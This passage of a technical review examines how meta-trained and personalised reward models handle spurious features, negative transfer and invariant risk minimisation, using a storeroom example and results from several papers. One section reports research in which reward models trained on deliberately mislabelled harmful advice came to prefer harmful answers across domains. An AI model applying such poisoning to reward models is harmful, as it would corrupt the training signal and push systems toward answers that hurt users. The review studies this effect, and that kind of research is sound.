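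Their remedy adds noise to the parameters that adaptation leaves unchanged, and penalises the information those parameters store about the training tasks. The model then incurs a smaller penalty if it takes information from the support set instead. The remedy lowered the two methods' errors on the rotated objects to 2.26 and 2.89, and raised accuracy on the characters to 83.3%. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large parameters, lowered the second method's error only from 8.48 to 6.86.

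The penalty would probably do less to stop a model from relying on redness. A rule that favours red boxes takes very little information compared with remembering the orientations of 50 objects, so a model could keep the rule and incur almost no penalty.

When preferences differ between training tasks, as when some users want long answers and others want short ones, the difference can force a model to use the support set, but only for the feature on which preferences differ. If all of those users also happened to choose answers with bullet points, the model could learn to adapt to length while rewarding bullet points regardless of what a new user chose.

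Reward models for individual users sometimes fail to adapt to the user. Variational Preference Learning, the method introduced in the 2024 paper on personalisation, uses an encoder to turn a user's comparisons into a short vector, which the reward model takes as input along with each response. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested the method on artificial users who cared about one of four things: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. At every setting of the method's main penalty, the vector was essentially the same for all users. The smaller of the paper's two reward models scored 57.03%, against 57.07% for a single Bradley-Terry model that served everyone.

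Kim and Kim suggest two reasons. The comparisons are noisy and hard to compress, which makes the vector unreliable early in training, and the reward model can already predict many labels from the text alone. They also describe a simple check, which is to reverse every choice a user made. This creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes, so the vector should change. The vector's average value changed sign in a working model but barely changed in a failed one.

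Training the encoder to produce this reversal and changing how the reward model reads the vector raised accuracy with four types of user to 61.56%. With only two types, the original method sometimes produced vectors that varied between users, but its accuracy was 62.37%, barely above the single model's 62.25%. A vector can therefore vary between users without helping the reward model much.

### In-context learners and the variety of training tasks

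How a model uses a new user's comparisons in its prompt, as in Singh and colleagues' FSPO, depends on its training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples and varied the number of different training tasks, each with its own eight weights.

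With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer predicted almost exactly like a method that averages the training tasks' weights, giving more influence to tasks that fit the examples in the prompt. This method's prior gives zero probability to any other task, so it is even harder to correct than the Gaussian prior. If redness had a weight between 0.7 and 0.9 in every training task, any average would also lie between 0.7 and 0.9, however many comparisons the new user supplied.

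The transformer's behaviour changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Below the threshold, more training data tied the transformer more closely to its training tasks, while above it, more data brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, which pulls all weights towards zero and can learn unseen tasks. The threshold was higher for larger networks and lower with weight decay.

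The result is encouraging, but Raventós and colleagues drew every weight at random from a distribution centred on zero, so no feature kept the same weight from task to task. Training on a million storerooms where the large boxes are red would presumably not teach a model to ignore redness. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) applies the same approach to preferences. It describes its scoring functions as interpolating across the training tasks, which suggests that they too depend on what those tasks cover.

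Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tested spurious features directly in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Their main task was telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The background, water or land, matched the type of bird in 90% of the examples in each prompt, but the test pictures were balanced. They represented each picture as a list of numbers from an existing image model and trained a transformer with 80 million parameters on two million sequences. They also made a harder dataset by adding a strong signal for the background to each list. These are classification tasks, not reward models, but in both cases a model can rely on either a causal feature or a spurious one.

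With ordinary training, the transformer memorised the task. To prevent this, the researchers put the numbers in a different order for each sequence, so the model had to work out from the examples what each position meant. They also tried training on balanced queries, in which the background no longer predicted the bird. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

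| Training | Original, 4 examples | Original, 512 examples | Strong background, 4 examples | Strong background, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.0% | 84.8% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Shuffled | 70.9% | 92.6% | 10.9% | 77.5% |
| Balanced queries | 87.9% | 86.9% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Shuffled, balanced queries | 68.4% | 92.0% | 61.9% | 90.2% |

Without shuffling, the model did no better with 512 examples than with four, because it had already stored the answer in its parameters. Shuffling made it use the examples, but with the stronger background it relied on the spurious feature and also needed balanced queries to reach 90%. To build balanced queries, a developer has to know what the spurious feature is and label it in the training data.

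The model trained with both techniques had apparently learned to ignore one particular background signal, not to avoid spurious features in general. After training on the original pictures, it scored 0% on the mismatched pictures in the version with the stronger background, and 100% on the matched ones. When the researchers asked it to identify the background instead of the bird, it got only 54.4% right, apparently because it was still ignoring that signal. Adaptation can thus fail to restore a feature as well as fail to remove one.

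To encourage a more general rule, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained on pairs drawn from 191 categories of plants and animals. They created a new spurious feature for each pair by swapping a random set of the numbers between a minority of the pictures in the two categories. The best version of their method got 99.1% of the mismatched pictures right on categories that were not used in training. Standard training on the same examples reached 98.4%, so these spurious features were fairly easy to overcome.

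The birds were a harder test, because this model had never trained on that dataset. With 256 examples in the prompt, it reached 92.2% on the worst combination. GroupDRO, a standard method that focuses on the group with the highest loss, reached 89.8% when trained on the same number of examples. But with the strong background signal, the model fell to 2.3%, while GroupDRO still reached 78.6%. When the researchers varied the strength of the signal, the model coped well until the signal was about 40% as large as the average list of numbers for a picture. They suspect that the model had specialised in the kind of spurious feature they created for training. If so, training tasks need to vary in the type and strength of their spurious features as well as in their subject matter.

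## How negative transfer is measured and where it has been found

Negative transfer occurs only when a learner does worse on a new task than it would have done without the training tasks. A reward model that still relies on a spurious feature after adaptation may do better on the new task because of its earlier training, since that training may also have taught it something useful. To detect negative transfer, researchers have to train the learner twice, with and without the training tasks, and compare the results.

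*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) gives the usual measure, the negative transfer gap. Let $S$ be the data from the training tasks, $T$ the data available from the new task, $\theta$ the learning algorithm and $\epsilon$ its error rate on the new task. Then

$$\text{gap}=\epsilon\big(\theta(S,T)\big)-\epsilon\big(\theta(\varnothing,T)\big).$$

A positive gap means negative transfer. In the earlier example where size and redness always varied together, the adapted model misranked 42% of pairs and a model with no earlier training misranked 25%, so the gap was 17 percentage points. The twentyfold reduction in comparisons that Hejna and Sadigh reported is positive transfer, because the baseline had not been trained on earlier tasks.

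*Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) explains why both terms need the same algorithm. If each term used the best possible algorithm, the gap could never be positive, because that algorithm could ignore $S$. If only the second term used the best algorithm, a poor algorithm that ignored $S$ would show negative transfer even though nothing had transferred.

### How the baseline changes the answer

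Whether a reward model's accuracy on new data looks like a failure or a success depends on what it is compared with. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama reward model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness, using labels from a smaller model. The reward model then ranked 54.4% of pairs correctly on Anthropic Helpful, another helpfulness dataset that was not in its training data.

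| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward model on HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | −21.3 |
| A model of the same size trained on Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | −18.2 |
| The smaller model that supplied the labels | 53.0% | +1.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0% | +4.4 |

The first row shows a large fall in accuracy, but that doesn't necessarily mean negative transfer, because a model without the earlier training might have done even worse. The model in the second row had learned from Anthropic Helpful's own labels, which the other model lacked. The smaller model had also trained on HelpSteer3. Guessing is the only comparison that leaves out the earlier preference training, and transfer was slightly positive relative to guessing.

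*A Survey on Negative Transfer* considers the gap impossible to compute when the new task has no labelled data. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) instead uses a random guess as the baseline, and argues that negative transfer would not happen because even a bad transfer method would do better than that. This is too optimistic for reward models, which can be wrong more often than a coin toss. For instance, accuracy fell to 17% when Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours of the cubes.

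The answer also depends on how much data the new task provides. In the earlier storeroom where size and redness vary independently, the meta-trained model again starts with the correct weight on size and a weight of 0.8 on redness, with a variance of 0.01. A second model was not trained on any earlier tasks, and its prior on each weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the approximate average share of pairs that each model misranks.

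| New comparisons | Meta-trained model | No earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 50% |
| 1 | 21% | 35% |
| 10 | 20% | 9% |
| 100 | 12% | 3% |

Meta-training helps at first, but by the tenth comparison the meta-trained model has a higher error than the model without earlier tasks. The meta-trained model's error never rises, but the other model learns faster because it has no strong prior about redness to overcome. These comparisons are graded, so with ordinary labels meta-training would start to hurt later.

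Xu and colleagues found that ordinary pre-training did worse than no pre-training, which is a clear case of negative transfer in reward learning. They did not trace the result to a spurious feature, and averaging conflicting rewards could explain it.

### Task confounders in image classification

The idea of a task confounder comes from image classification. In *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) examined whether what a model learns from one task can harm its performance on another. They drew 400 small classification tasks from miniImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, and used 300 for training and 100 for testing. In each task, a model had to use a few examples to distinguish between a few categories.

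They took a model halfway through MAML training, with parameters $\psi$, and adapted it to test task $j$ in two ways. One copy adapted directly to the support set of task $j$, giving parameters $\psi_j$. The other adapted first to training task $i$ and then to task $j$, giving $\psi_{i\to j}$. The researchers divided the second copy's loss on the query set $Q_j$ by the first copy's:

$$R_{i,j}=\frac{\mathcal L(\psi_{i\to j},Q_j)}{\mathcal L(\psi_j,Q_j)}.$$

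Wang and colleagues count any ratio above 1 as negative transfer. If the losses are 1.2 and 1.0, for example, $R$ is 1.2, so training on task $i$ did harm. The ratios fell as training went on, but some always stayed above 1. The same happened with three other meta-learning methods. The researchers also trained models on batches that mixed helpful and harmful tasks in different proportions, but this did not cancel out the harm.

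Both copies start from the same half-trained model, so $R$ measures the effect of one extra task on a model that has already trained on many. Unlike the negative transfer gap, it can't show whether meta-training as a whole was worse than none.

A ratio above 1 could also have a simpler explanation than a spurious feature. MAML chooses $\psi$ as a good starting point for adaptation, and the detour moves the model away from it. In addition, the numbering of categories in few-shot classification is usually arbitrary, so the first output might mean "dog" in one task and "ship" in the next, and a model that has just learned the first meaning has to unlearn it.

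Wang and colleagues explain the harm with a causal graph. The label $Y_i$ of task $i$ causes both image features specific to that task, $A^i$, and features shared with task $j$. Task $j$ has its own specific features, $A^j$, which have no causal connection with $Y_i$. A model that learns both tasks together learns both sets of features, and may use $A^j$ to predict $Y_i$. The researchers call this misleading connection a task confounder. The graph would need some changes to describe a reward model, because in a preference task the features of a behaviour cause the label, rather than the label causing the features.

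### The theorem about correlated labels

Their main theoretical result concerns two tasks with labels of +1 or −1, each equally common. The best classifier for one task gives weight to the other task's features if the correlation between the labels is "not equal to 0.5". This wording is confusing, because the appendix shows that 0.5 refers to the probability $p$ that the two labels agree. The correlation is $2p-1$, so the condition is that the correlation is not zero.

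The proof assumes that each task's features follow a normal distribution whose mean changes sign with the label. Let $a$ and $b$ be the evidence from the features of tasks $i$ and $j$, each equal to half the log-odds that those features give for their own task's label. The log-odds that $Y_i$ is +1 are then

$$2a+\log\frac{p\,e^{b}+(1-p)\,e^{-b}}{p\,e^{-b}+(1-p)\,e^{b}}.$$

At $p=0.5$ the second term is zero, so the classifier ignores the other task's features. At $p=1$ the term equals $2b$, and the classifier relies on both sets of features. If $p=0.8$, $b=1$ and the task's own features are uninformative ($a=0$), the classifier predicts +1 with probability 0.73 from the other task's features alone. Wang and colleagues work out only the case $p=1$, but the formula gives the same conclusion for any $p$ other than 0.5.

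The theorem also includes the claim that, with limited data, the best classifier gives weight to the other task's features even when $p=0.5$. The appendix includes this claim but no derivation, and its calculation for $p=0.5$ gives those features zero weight. A classifier fitted to a small sample would probably use those features anyway, because small samples usually contain some chance correlation, but that is ordinary overfitting.

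While the labels remain correlated, the other task's features supply information that the task's own features lack, as redness does when the camera measures size only roughly, so using them isn't a mistake. The harm begins when a new task has a different $p$, which the theorem doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues observed the harm and inferred from the graph that task confounders caused it. They did not alter a feature to see whether the loss ratio changed.

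### The MetaCRL remedy

Wang and colleagues propose MetaCRL, an addition to existing meta-learners that is meant to remove task confounders. It first represents each image as a set of factors, with a penalty meant to keep the factors distinct. A small network then takes the average image in a task as input and assigns each factor a weight. Further penalties favor using few factors for each task and different factors for different tasks.

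MetaCRL then tries to ensure that the chosen factors are causal. It fits the factors and their weights on the support sets, and adjusts them so that they also work on the query sets. The reasoning is that the two sets contain different examples, so only a causal factor should be reliable in both. However, this step would not remove a spurious correlation that appears in both sets, like the one between size and redness.

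The table shows the results of adding MetaCRL or one of two existing methods to MAML. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, and models had one example of each character or category. The last column gives the change in accuracy on tasks that the researchers selected because those tasks had shown negative transfer.

| Added to MAML | Omniglot | miniImageNet | Selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.15% | 33.16% | 0 |
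| MetaMix | 91.97% | 38.97% | +0.42 |
| Dropout-Bins | 92.89% | 39.66% | −0.14 |
| MetaCRL | 93.00% | 41.55% | +4.12 |

The last column is the best evidence for the proposed explanation, because the other two methods hardly helped on those tasks. With three other meta-learners, MetaCRL gained 3.56 to 6.19 points on the same tasks. After training with MetaCRL, almost no training task harmed a test task, as measured by $R$.

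But MetaCRL improved MAML by 8.4 points on ordinary miniImageNet tasks, twice as much as on the selected ones. If it helped mainly by removing task confounders, one would expect a larger gain on the selected tasks. It also did clearly better than plain MAML even after the researchers removed the penalties that separate the factors. Its lead over Dropout-Bins was mostly small in predicting drug activity and object poses. Wang and colleagues did not test it on preferences.

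### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

Le and colleagues studied reward models across six preference datasets. Three concern helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The researchers trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it, without adaptation, on the other two of the same kind. They did this with two families of language model, Llama and Qwen, which gave 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and test dataset.

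The setup imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, trains on the true labels for half of a dataset, then labels the other half. A larger model, the student, trains only on the teacher's labels. The main transfer score is the student's accuracy on the new dataset minus the teacher's. The net transfer score also subtracts any amount by which the student's accuracy falls below the teacher's on the original dataset.

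A negative value of either score is not negative transfer in the strict sense, because the teacher also trained on the earlier dataset. The net score can be negative even for the method that works best on the new data. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons and the weak model picks the labels. After training on HelpSteer3, the SEAM Llama student had the highest accuracy of any method on Anthropic Helpful, at 62.9%, which was 9.95 points better than its teacher. But it was 15.67 points worse than the teacher on HelpSteer3, so its net score was −5.72.

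Negative scores were rare for students that only imitated the teacher's labels. The lowest was −0.04, for a Qwen student moving from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. Other training methods sometimes scored lower. A method that encourages confident predictions scored −1.58 on the same pair of datasets, and SEAM scored −10.79 when a Qwen student moved from RAIL to Anthropic Harmless.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset replaces generally useful features with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original language model and penalises the student for moving away from it. For a response of $n$ tokens, they add

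$$\frac{\lambda}{nd}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert h_t-h_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

to the loss, where $h_t$ is the student's internal state at token $t$ in the last layer, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's state and $d$ is the number of values in each state. This resembles Gleave and Habryka's penalty for moving away from average reward weights, but it acts on what the model computes rather than on its parameters.

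Anchoring raised the accuracy of the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful and from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback. It also improved accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself. Penalising parameter changes instead of anchoring helped more on UltraFeedback but less on Anthropic Helpful. Anchored reward models picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 2.2 percentage points more often, on average, than models trained without anchoring. Anchoring added about 14% to training time.

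Anchored students beat their teachers on the new data in 23 of the 24 combinations. The exception was the Qwen student transferred from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, which scored −2.61, with an accuracy of 56.8% against the teacher's 59.4%. The student without anchoring had reached 59.4%, so anchoring lowered accuracy in this case. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it acts on did not close the gap. A Qwen model of the same size trained on HelpSteer3's true labels also did slightly worse than the teacher, at 58.4%, so bad labels from the teacher were not the main reason. SEAM reached 67.6%, but its accuracy on HelpSteer3 was more than 11 points below the teacher's.

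Across all 24 combinations, anchored students were on average 5.45 points less accurate than models trained on the new dataset's labels, and models trained on the original dataset's true labels were 5.22 points less accurate. Almost all of the anchored students' remaining shortfall therefore comes from the difference between the datasets.

Preferred responses in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in how people gave their judgments. The experiments do not identify which of these differences matters. A simple preference for longer responses can't explain the −2.61, because a model that always chose the longer response would have been right on 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, which is more than the anchored student got right.

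Measurements of the models' internal states showed that anchoring reduced drift from the original language model. Le and colleagues say this does not establish drift as the only cause, and they did not test for a particular spurious feature. Anchoring would also tend to preserve any spurious preference the language model already had.

### Harmful preferences that spread to other domains

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found a much larger effect when they trained existing reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, deliberately labeling the harmful answer as the better one. Before training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer in any of eight advice domains. It preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the other seven domains after training on medical pairs, and in 97% after training on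 financial pairs.

This is negative transfer in the strict sense, because the baseline is the same reward model without the extra training. With that training, the model also did far worse than guessing. However, its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about five points, and it still usually preferred the sound answer on a set of broad, open-ended questions.

Puri and Prakash propose a two-stage explanation. Narrow training first makes the model's internal representations of harmful and sound answers much more alike. Harmful labels then shift these representations slightly, so that harmful answers score higher. Training on a harmless preference for politeness caused the first change but not the second.

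The feature that spread was harmfulness itself, which the researchers had used to assign the labels, rather than something that happened to accompany the intended feature. The politeness experiment is closer to the problem of spurious features. Both answers in each training pair were sound and the label favoured the politer one, but the model came to prefer the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs. The politer answers in training contained more hedging, as did the harmful answers in the test. The model's scores correlated more strongly with hedging after training, so hedging is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not vary it separately.

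### Learning across users

Training on other users can also fail to help. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, tried to learn one set of instructions for personalising a language model to anybody. Following these instructions, the model turned a user's history into a short description of that user, then used the description to answer new questions. The model's parameters never changed. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the instructions to improve results for 40 training users, chose the version that worked best for 30 others, and applied it to 200 new users.

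One task was to predict which of 15 categories a user would give a news article, and the other was to predict a user's rating of a product from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the learned instructions with the handwritten ones the procedure started from. This is the right baseline for negative transfer because it removes only the learning from other users. They also repeated the procedure with each training user's description based on someone else's history.

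| Method | News categories, accuracy | Ratings, average error |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Description of a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Handwritten instructions | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Learned instructions | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Learned from mismatched histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| 20 of the user's own past items in the prompt | 79.0% | 0.250 |

The learned instructions did slightly worse than the handwritten ones on both tasks, but the differences were well within chance ($p=0.85$ and $p=0.52$), so they are not evidence of negative transfer. Training on 40 users instead of 10 did not consistently help. Putting a user's past ratings in the prompt worked much better than any description of the user, probably because a short description loses details of how they rate things.

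Byrne and colleagues argue that the procedure could not have learned to adapt, because its measure of success did not depend on whether a description matched the user. On the 30 validation users, the learned instructions scored 0.833 on news with the correct histories and 0.800 with mismatched ones. The difference was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.117, so a sizeable effect is still possible. Results from the test users also cast some doubt on the argument, because a fixed method of describing users reached 74.5% on news with the right person's history, eight points more than with a description of somebody else.

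The same two controls would be useful for evaluating reward models for individual users. If a meta-trained model does no better than its starting point, or does just as well with another user's comparisons, it has not learned to use the comparisons. The study didn't use a reward model or test a spurious feature, so it can't show whether such a feature would survive adaptation.

### The missing experiment

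A brief search found no study that adds a spurious feature to the training tasks of a meta-trained reward model and tracks its effect as the model adapts to a new task. The closest reward-model experiment, an odd-one-out test in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), adds a feature to a single source task and does not include few-shot adaptation. Harutyunyan and colleagues added features to many tasks, but their models classified images.

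*Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) describes a way to build suitable tasks, although it also concerns image classifiers. The correlation between an attribute and the label differs between the support set and the query set, so a classifier that adapts to the attribute fails on the query set. In the box example, the larger box could be red in the support set and blue in the query set. A researcher who instead wanted to teach the model to rely on redness would keep it correlated with size in both sets of every training task and break the correlation only in the new task.

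The experiment would need three versions of the same reward model. The first would be meta-trained on tasks where the large boxes are red, the second on the same tasks with colours assigned at random, and the third would have no meta-training. If the first did worse than the third after adaptation, that would be negative transfer. If it also did worse than the second, the planted correlation would explain the difference between those two. The researchers would have to repeat the test with different numbers of new comparisons, because in the storeroom example meta-training helped with one comparison and hurt with ten.

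## Methods that look for features stable across environments

Suppose an engineer collects comparisons in two storerooms. The annotator always prefers the larger box, which is the red one in 90% of comparisons in the first storeroom and 60% in the second. Redness predicts the annotator's choice in both storerooms, but much better in the first, while size predicts it equally well in both. A training method could reject redness because its predictive accuracy varies between storerooms, even if nobody had suspected that colour might be a problem.

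An environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions. A feature is invariant if its relation to the preference label is the same in every environment. According to the invariance principle, causal features stay invariant when conditions change, but spurious correlations usually don't, because they depend on incidental details of those conditions.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs of cows, of which 80% show green pasture in one country and 90% in another. Developers normally shuffle such datasets together, which removes the evidence that the link between cows and grass varies by country. In a numerical example from the same paper, one variable causes an outcome, which in turn causes a second variable. The best prediction from both variables gives the second variable a weight of 0.91 in one environment and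 0.95 in the other. The best prediction from the first variable alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. Ordinary training would rely mostly on the second variable, because it predicts the outcome better.

The principle requires the link from causal features to the label to be the same in every environment, and the spurious correlations to differ between the training environments. The developer must also know which environment each comparison came from, and the model's inputs must capture the causal features equally well in every environment. If one storeroom had a better camera than the other, measured size would predict the label better there, so size would fail the test despite being a causal feature.

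### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the principle into a training method, invariant risk minimisation. It divides the model into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features, and a final layer $w$, which turns them into a prediction. Let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The method solves

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

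The constraint requires the same final layer to be the best one in every environment. If the representation includes redness, the best final layer for the first storeroom gives redness a larger weight than the best one for the second, so no single final layer is best in both.

This problem is very hard to solve directly, because checking the constraint means solving another optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version uses a penalty instead. For a reward model $r$, it minimises

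$$\sum_e\left[R^e(r)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dk}R^e(k\,r)\Big|_{k=1}\right)^2\right],$$

where $k$ multiplies every reward. If raising $k$ slightly above 1 would lower the loss in one storeroom, the model's reward gaps are too small for that storeroom. If it would raise the loss in the other, the gaps are too large there. The penalty is zero only when the gaps are the right size in every environment. With the Bradley-Terry model, the derivative is $-\mathbb{E}_e[g\,\sigma(-g)]$, where $g$ is the reward of the preferred item minus the reward of the rejected one.

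To apply this to the boxes, suppose that every comparison has one red box and one blue one, and that the camera correctly identifies the larger box 70% of the time, whatever its colour. The reward model gives one weight to the box that looks larger and another to the red box. Pooled training gives weights of 0.85 and 1.10 respectively, so the model prefers the red box even when the blue one looks larger. The table compares this model with three alternatives, using $\lambda=100$.

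| Weights (apparent size, red) | Loss, 90% red | Loss, 60% red | Sum of squared derivatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 1.10 (pooled training) | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.030 | 3.97 |
| 0, 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.054 | 6.56 |
| 0.85, 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |

Only the last two rows have no penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a model that ignores everything is also invariant, so the method needs the ordinary loss to select the size model. In training, the size model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the pooled model. But in a third storeroom, where the larger box is red only 10% of the time, the pooled model's accuracy falls to 10%, while the size model's stays at 70%.

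The result depends on how much the storerooms differ. If the larger box is red 90% of the time in one storeroom and 60% in the other, the size model has a lower total than the pooled model once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7. With 80% and 70%, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 67, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the difference. If the larger box were red 90% of the time in both storerooms, the best model would use both features and have no penalty. Its loss would be 0.29 in each storeroom, less than half that of the size model.

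### How many environments the method needs

*Invariant Risk Minimization* includes a guarantee for environments that were not in the training data. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the guarantee applies when the representation and the final layer are both linear and the training environments are diverse enough.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments invariant risk minimization needs. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and $d_e$ others have a relation that changes between environments. They assume unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments. In the linear case, the method finds the best invariant predictor if $E>d_e$. If $E\le d_e$, its solution relies on features that are not invariant, and a predictor that uses only those features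 can have a lower loss than the best invariant one.

The storerooms satisfy this condition, with two environments and one unstable feature. Suppose some boxes also have a barcode. The larger box has the barcode in 60% of comparisons in the first storeroom and 90% in the second, the reverse of the pattern for redness. Neither feature is stable on its own, but their sum is, because in both storerooms the larger box has both features 54% of the time, one of them 42% of the time and neither 4% of the time. A reward model that adds up redness and barcodes passes the test with no penalty. Its loss is 0.44, compared with 0.61 for the model that uses size. A third storeroom with a different pattern would expose the problem.

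A chatbot's answers could easily have hundreds of incidental features, and a developer would need more environments than features. Each of the 1,287 users in PRISM, a dataset of conversations, could count as an environment, but the users also differ in what they want.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for nonlinear models. There is a predictor that almost satisfies the invariance penalty and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training data. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves on nearly every input like a model trained the ordinary way. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find this predictor, but a low penalty doesn't rule it out.

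Experiments have also been discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original invariant risk minimisation paper, tested nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with several environments. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), found that ordinary training on the pooled data, when carefully implemented, matched the best results on every dataset.

They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. In the storerooms, an engineer who chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out comparisons would choose zero, because the pooled model scores 75% and the size model 70%. A larger $\lambda$ helps only in a storeroom where the correlation has changed, and the engineer has no comparisons from there.

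### A test on shortcuts in text

More recent evidence is favourable under controlled conditions. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, added shortcuts to three text classification tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and the genre of a film. They created the shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted irrelevant words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they used biased selection, for example by choosing reviews so that most were either helpful and positive or unhelpful and negative. They then reversed the shortcuts in the test data. The table gives accuracy on the book reviews.

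| Source of the shortcut | Ordinary training, shortcut holds | Invariant, shortcut holds | Ordinary training, shortcut reversed | Invariant, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Hidden common cause | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Biased selection | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |

In all nine combinations of task and shortcut, invariant risk minimisation raised accuracy on the reversed data by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lowered it by 2.2 to 11.7 points where the shortcut still held. The benefit tended to grow with the difference between the two training environments and disappeared when they were identical.

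This result is consistent with the theory, because the experiment was close to the conditions under which Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the method works. The researchers built in one shortcut, varied its strength between two environments, and trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Grunenwald and colleagues also mention an earlier study of text that found little benefit when the environments were ordinary genres, but more when researchers built them to differ in a known bias.

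The way they chose the penalty is a weakness. They set $\lambda$ to 100 because it usually gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which a developer would not have. They found that the exact value mattered little in most cases. However, in the experiments they used to choose it, ordinary training did better at every setting when the shortcut came from a hidden common cause, so the gains for that kind of shortcut seem to depend on the details of the experiment.

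The researchers also tested a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual pattern 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the pattern for the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%.

Shortcuts whose meaning the language model had already learned were harder to remove. One experiment on film reviews used the name Morgan Freeman as a cue for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when it didn't. With $\lambda=100$, these accuracies moved closer together, to 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without an added name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The penalty also overcorrected in one direction, making the model more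 accurate on positive reviews when Sandler's name was added.

### Tasks that differ in their true reward

In all these experiments, the correct answer depends on the text in the same way in every environment. A meta-trained reward model learns from tasks that differ in their true reward, so those tasks are not environments in the sense the method requires.

Suppose one user picks the longer answer 90% of the time and another picks the shorter answer 90% of the time. If a developer treats each user as an environment, the best weights on length are 2.2 and −2.2, and the only weight with no invariance penalty is zero. The invariant model then predicts both users' choices no better than a coin toss, although length alone would predict 90% of them with a separate weight for each user. Meta-training is supposed to find features like length and learn each user's weight from a few comparisons, but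 the invariance penalty removes these features.

The opposite mistake happens with redness. If the larger box is red equally often in every training task, redness has the same relation to the label everywhere and passes the test. This consistency also made the weight on redness slow to unlearn in the earlier storeroom example. The table shows what happens to each kind of feature when a developer treats tasks as environments.

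| Feature in the new task | Same relation to preferences in every training task | Relation differs between training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Kept, as with accuracy if every user wants it | Removed by mistake, as with length when users disagree about it |
| Spurious | Kept by mistake, as with redness when every large box is red | Removed, as with redness when its correlation with size varies |

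Grunenwald and colleagues note the same problem in their own setting, where the method cannot find a robust predictor if the strength of a causal link varies between environments, because this violates the method's assumption.

A feature's relation to preferences can also change when people's preferences stay the same. The medical experts, for example, receive answers full of jargon and prefer detailed ones. If one dataset has many experts and another has few, jargon may predict preferences differently in the two. Whether the method still works then depends on the model observing enough stable information about what people want.

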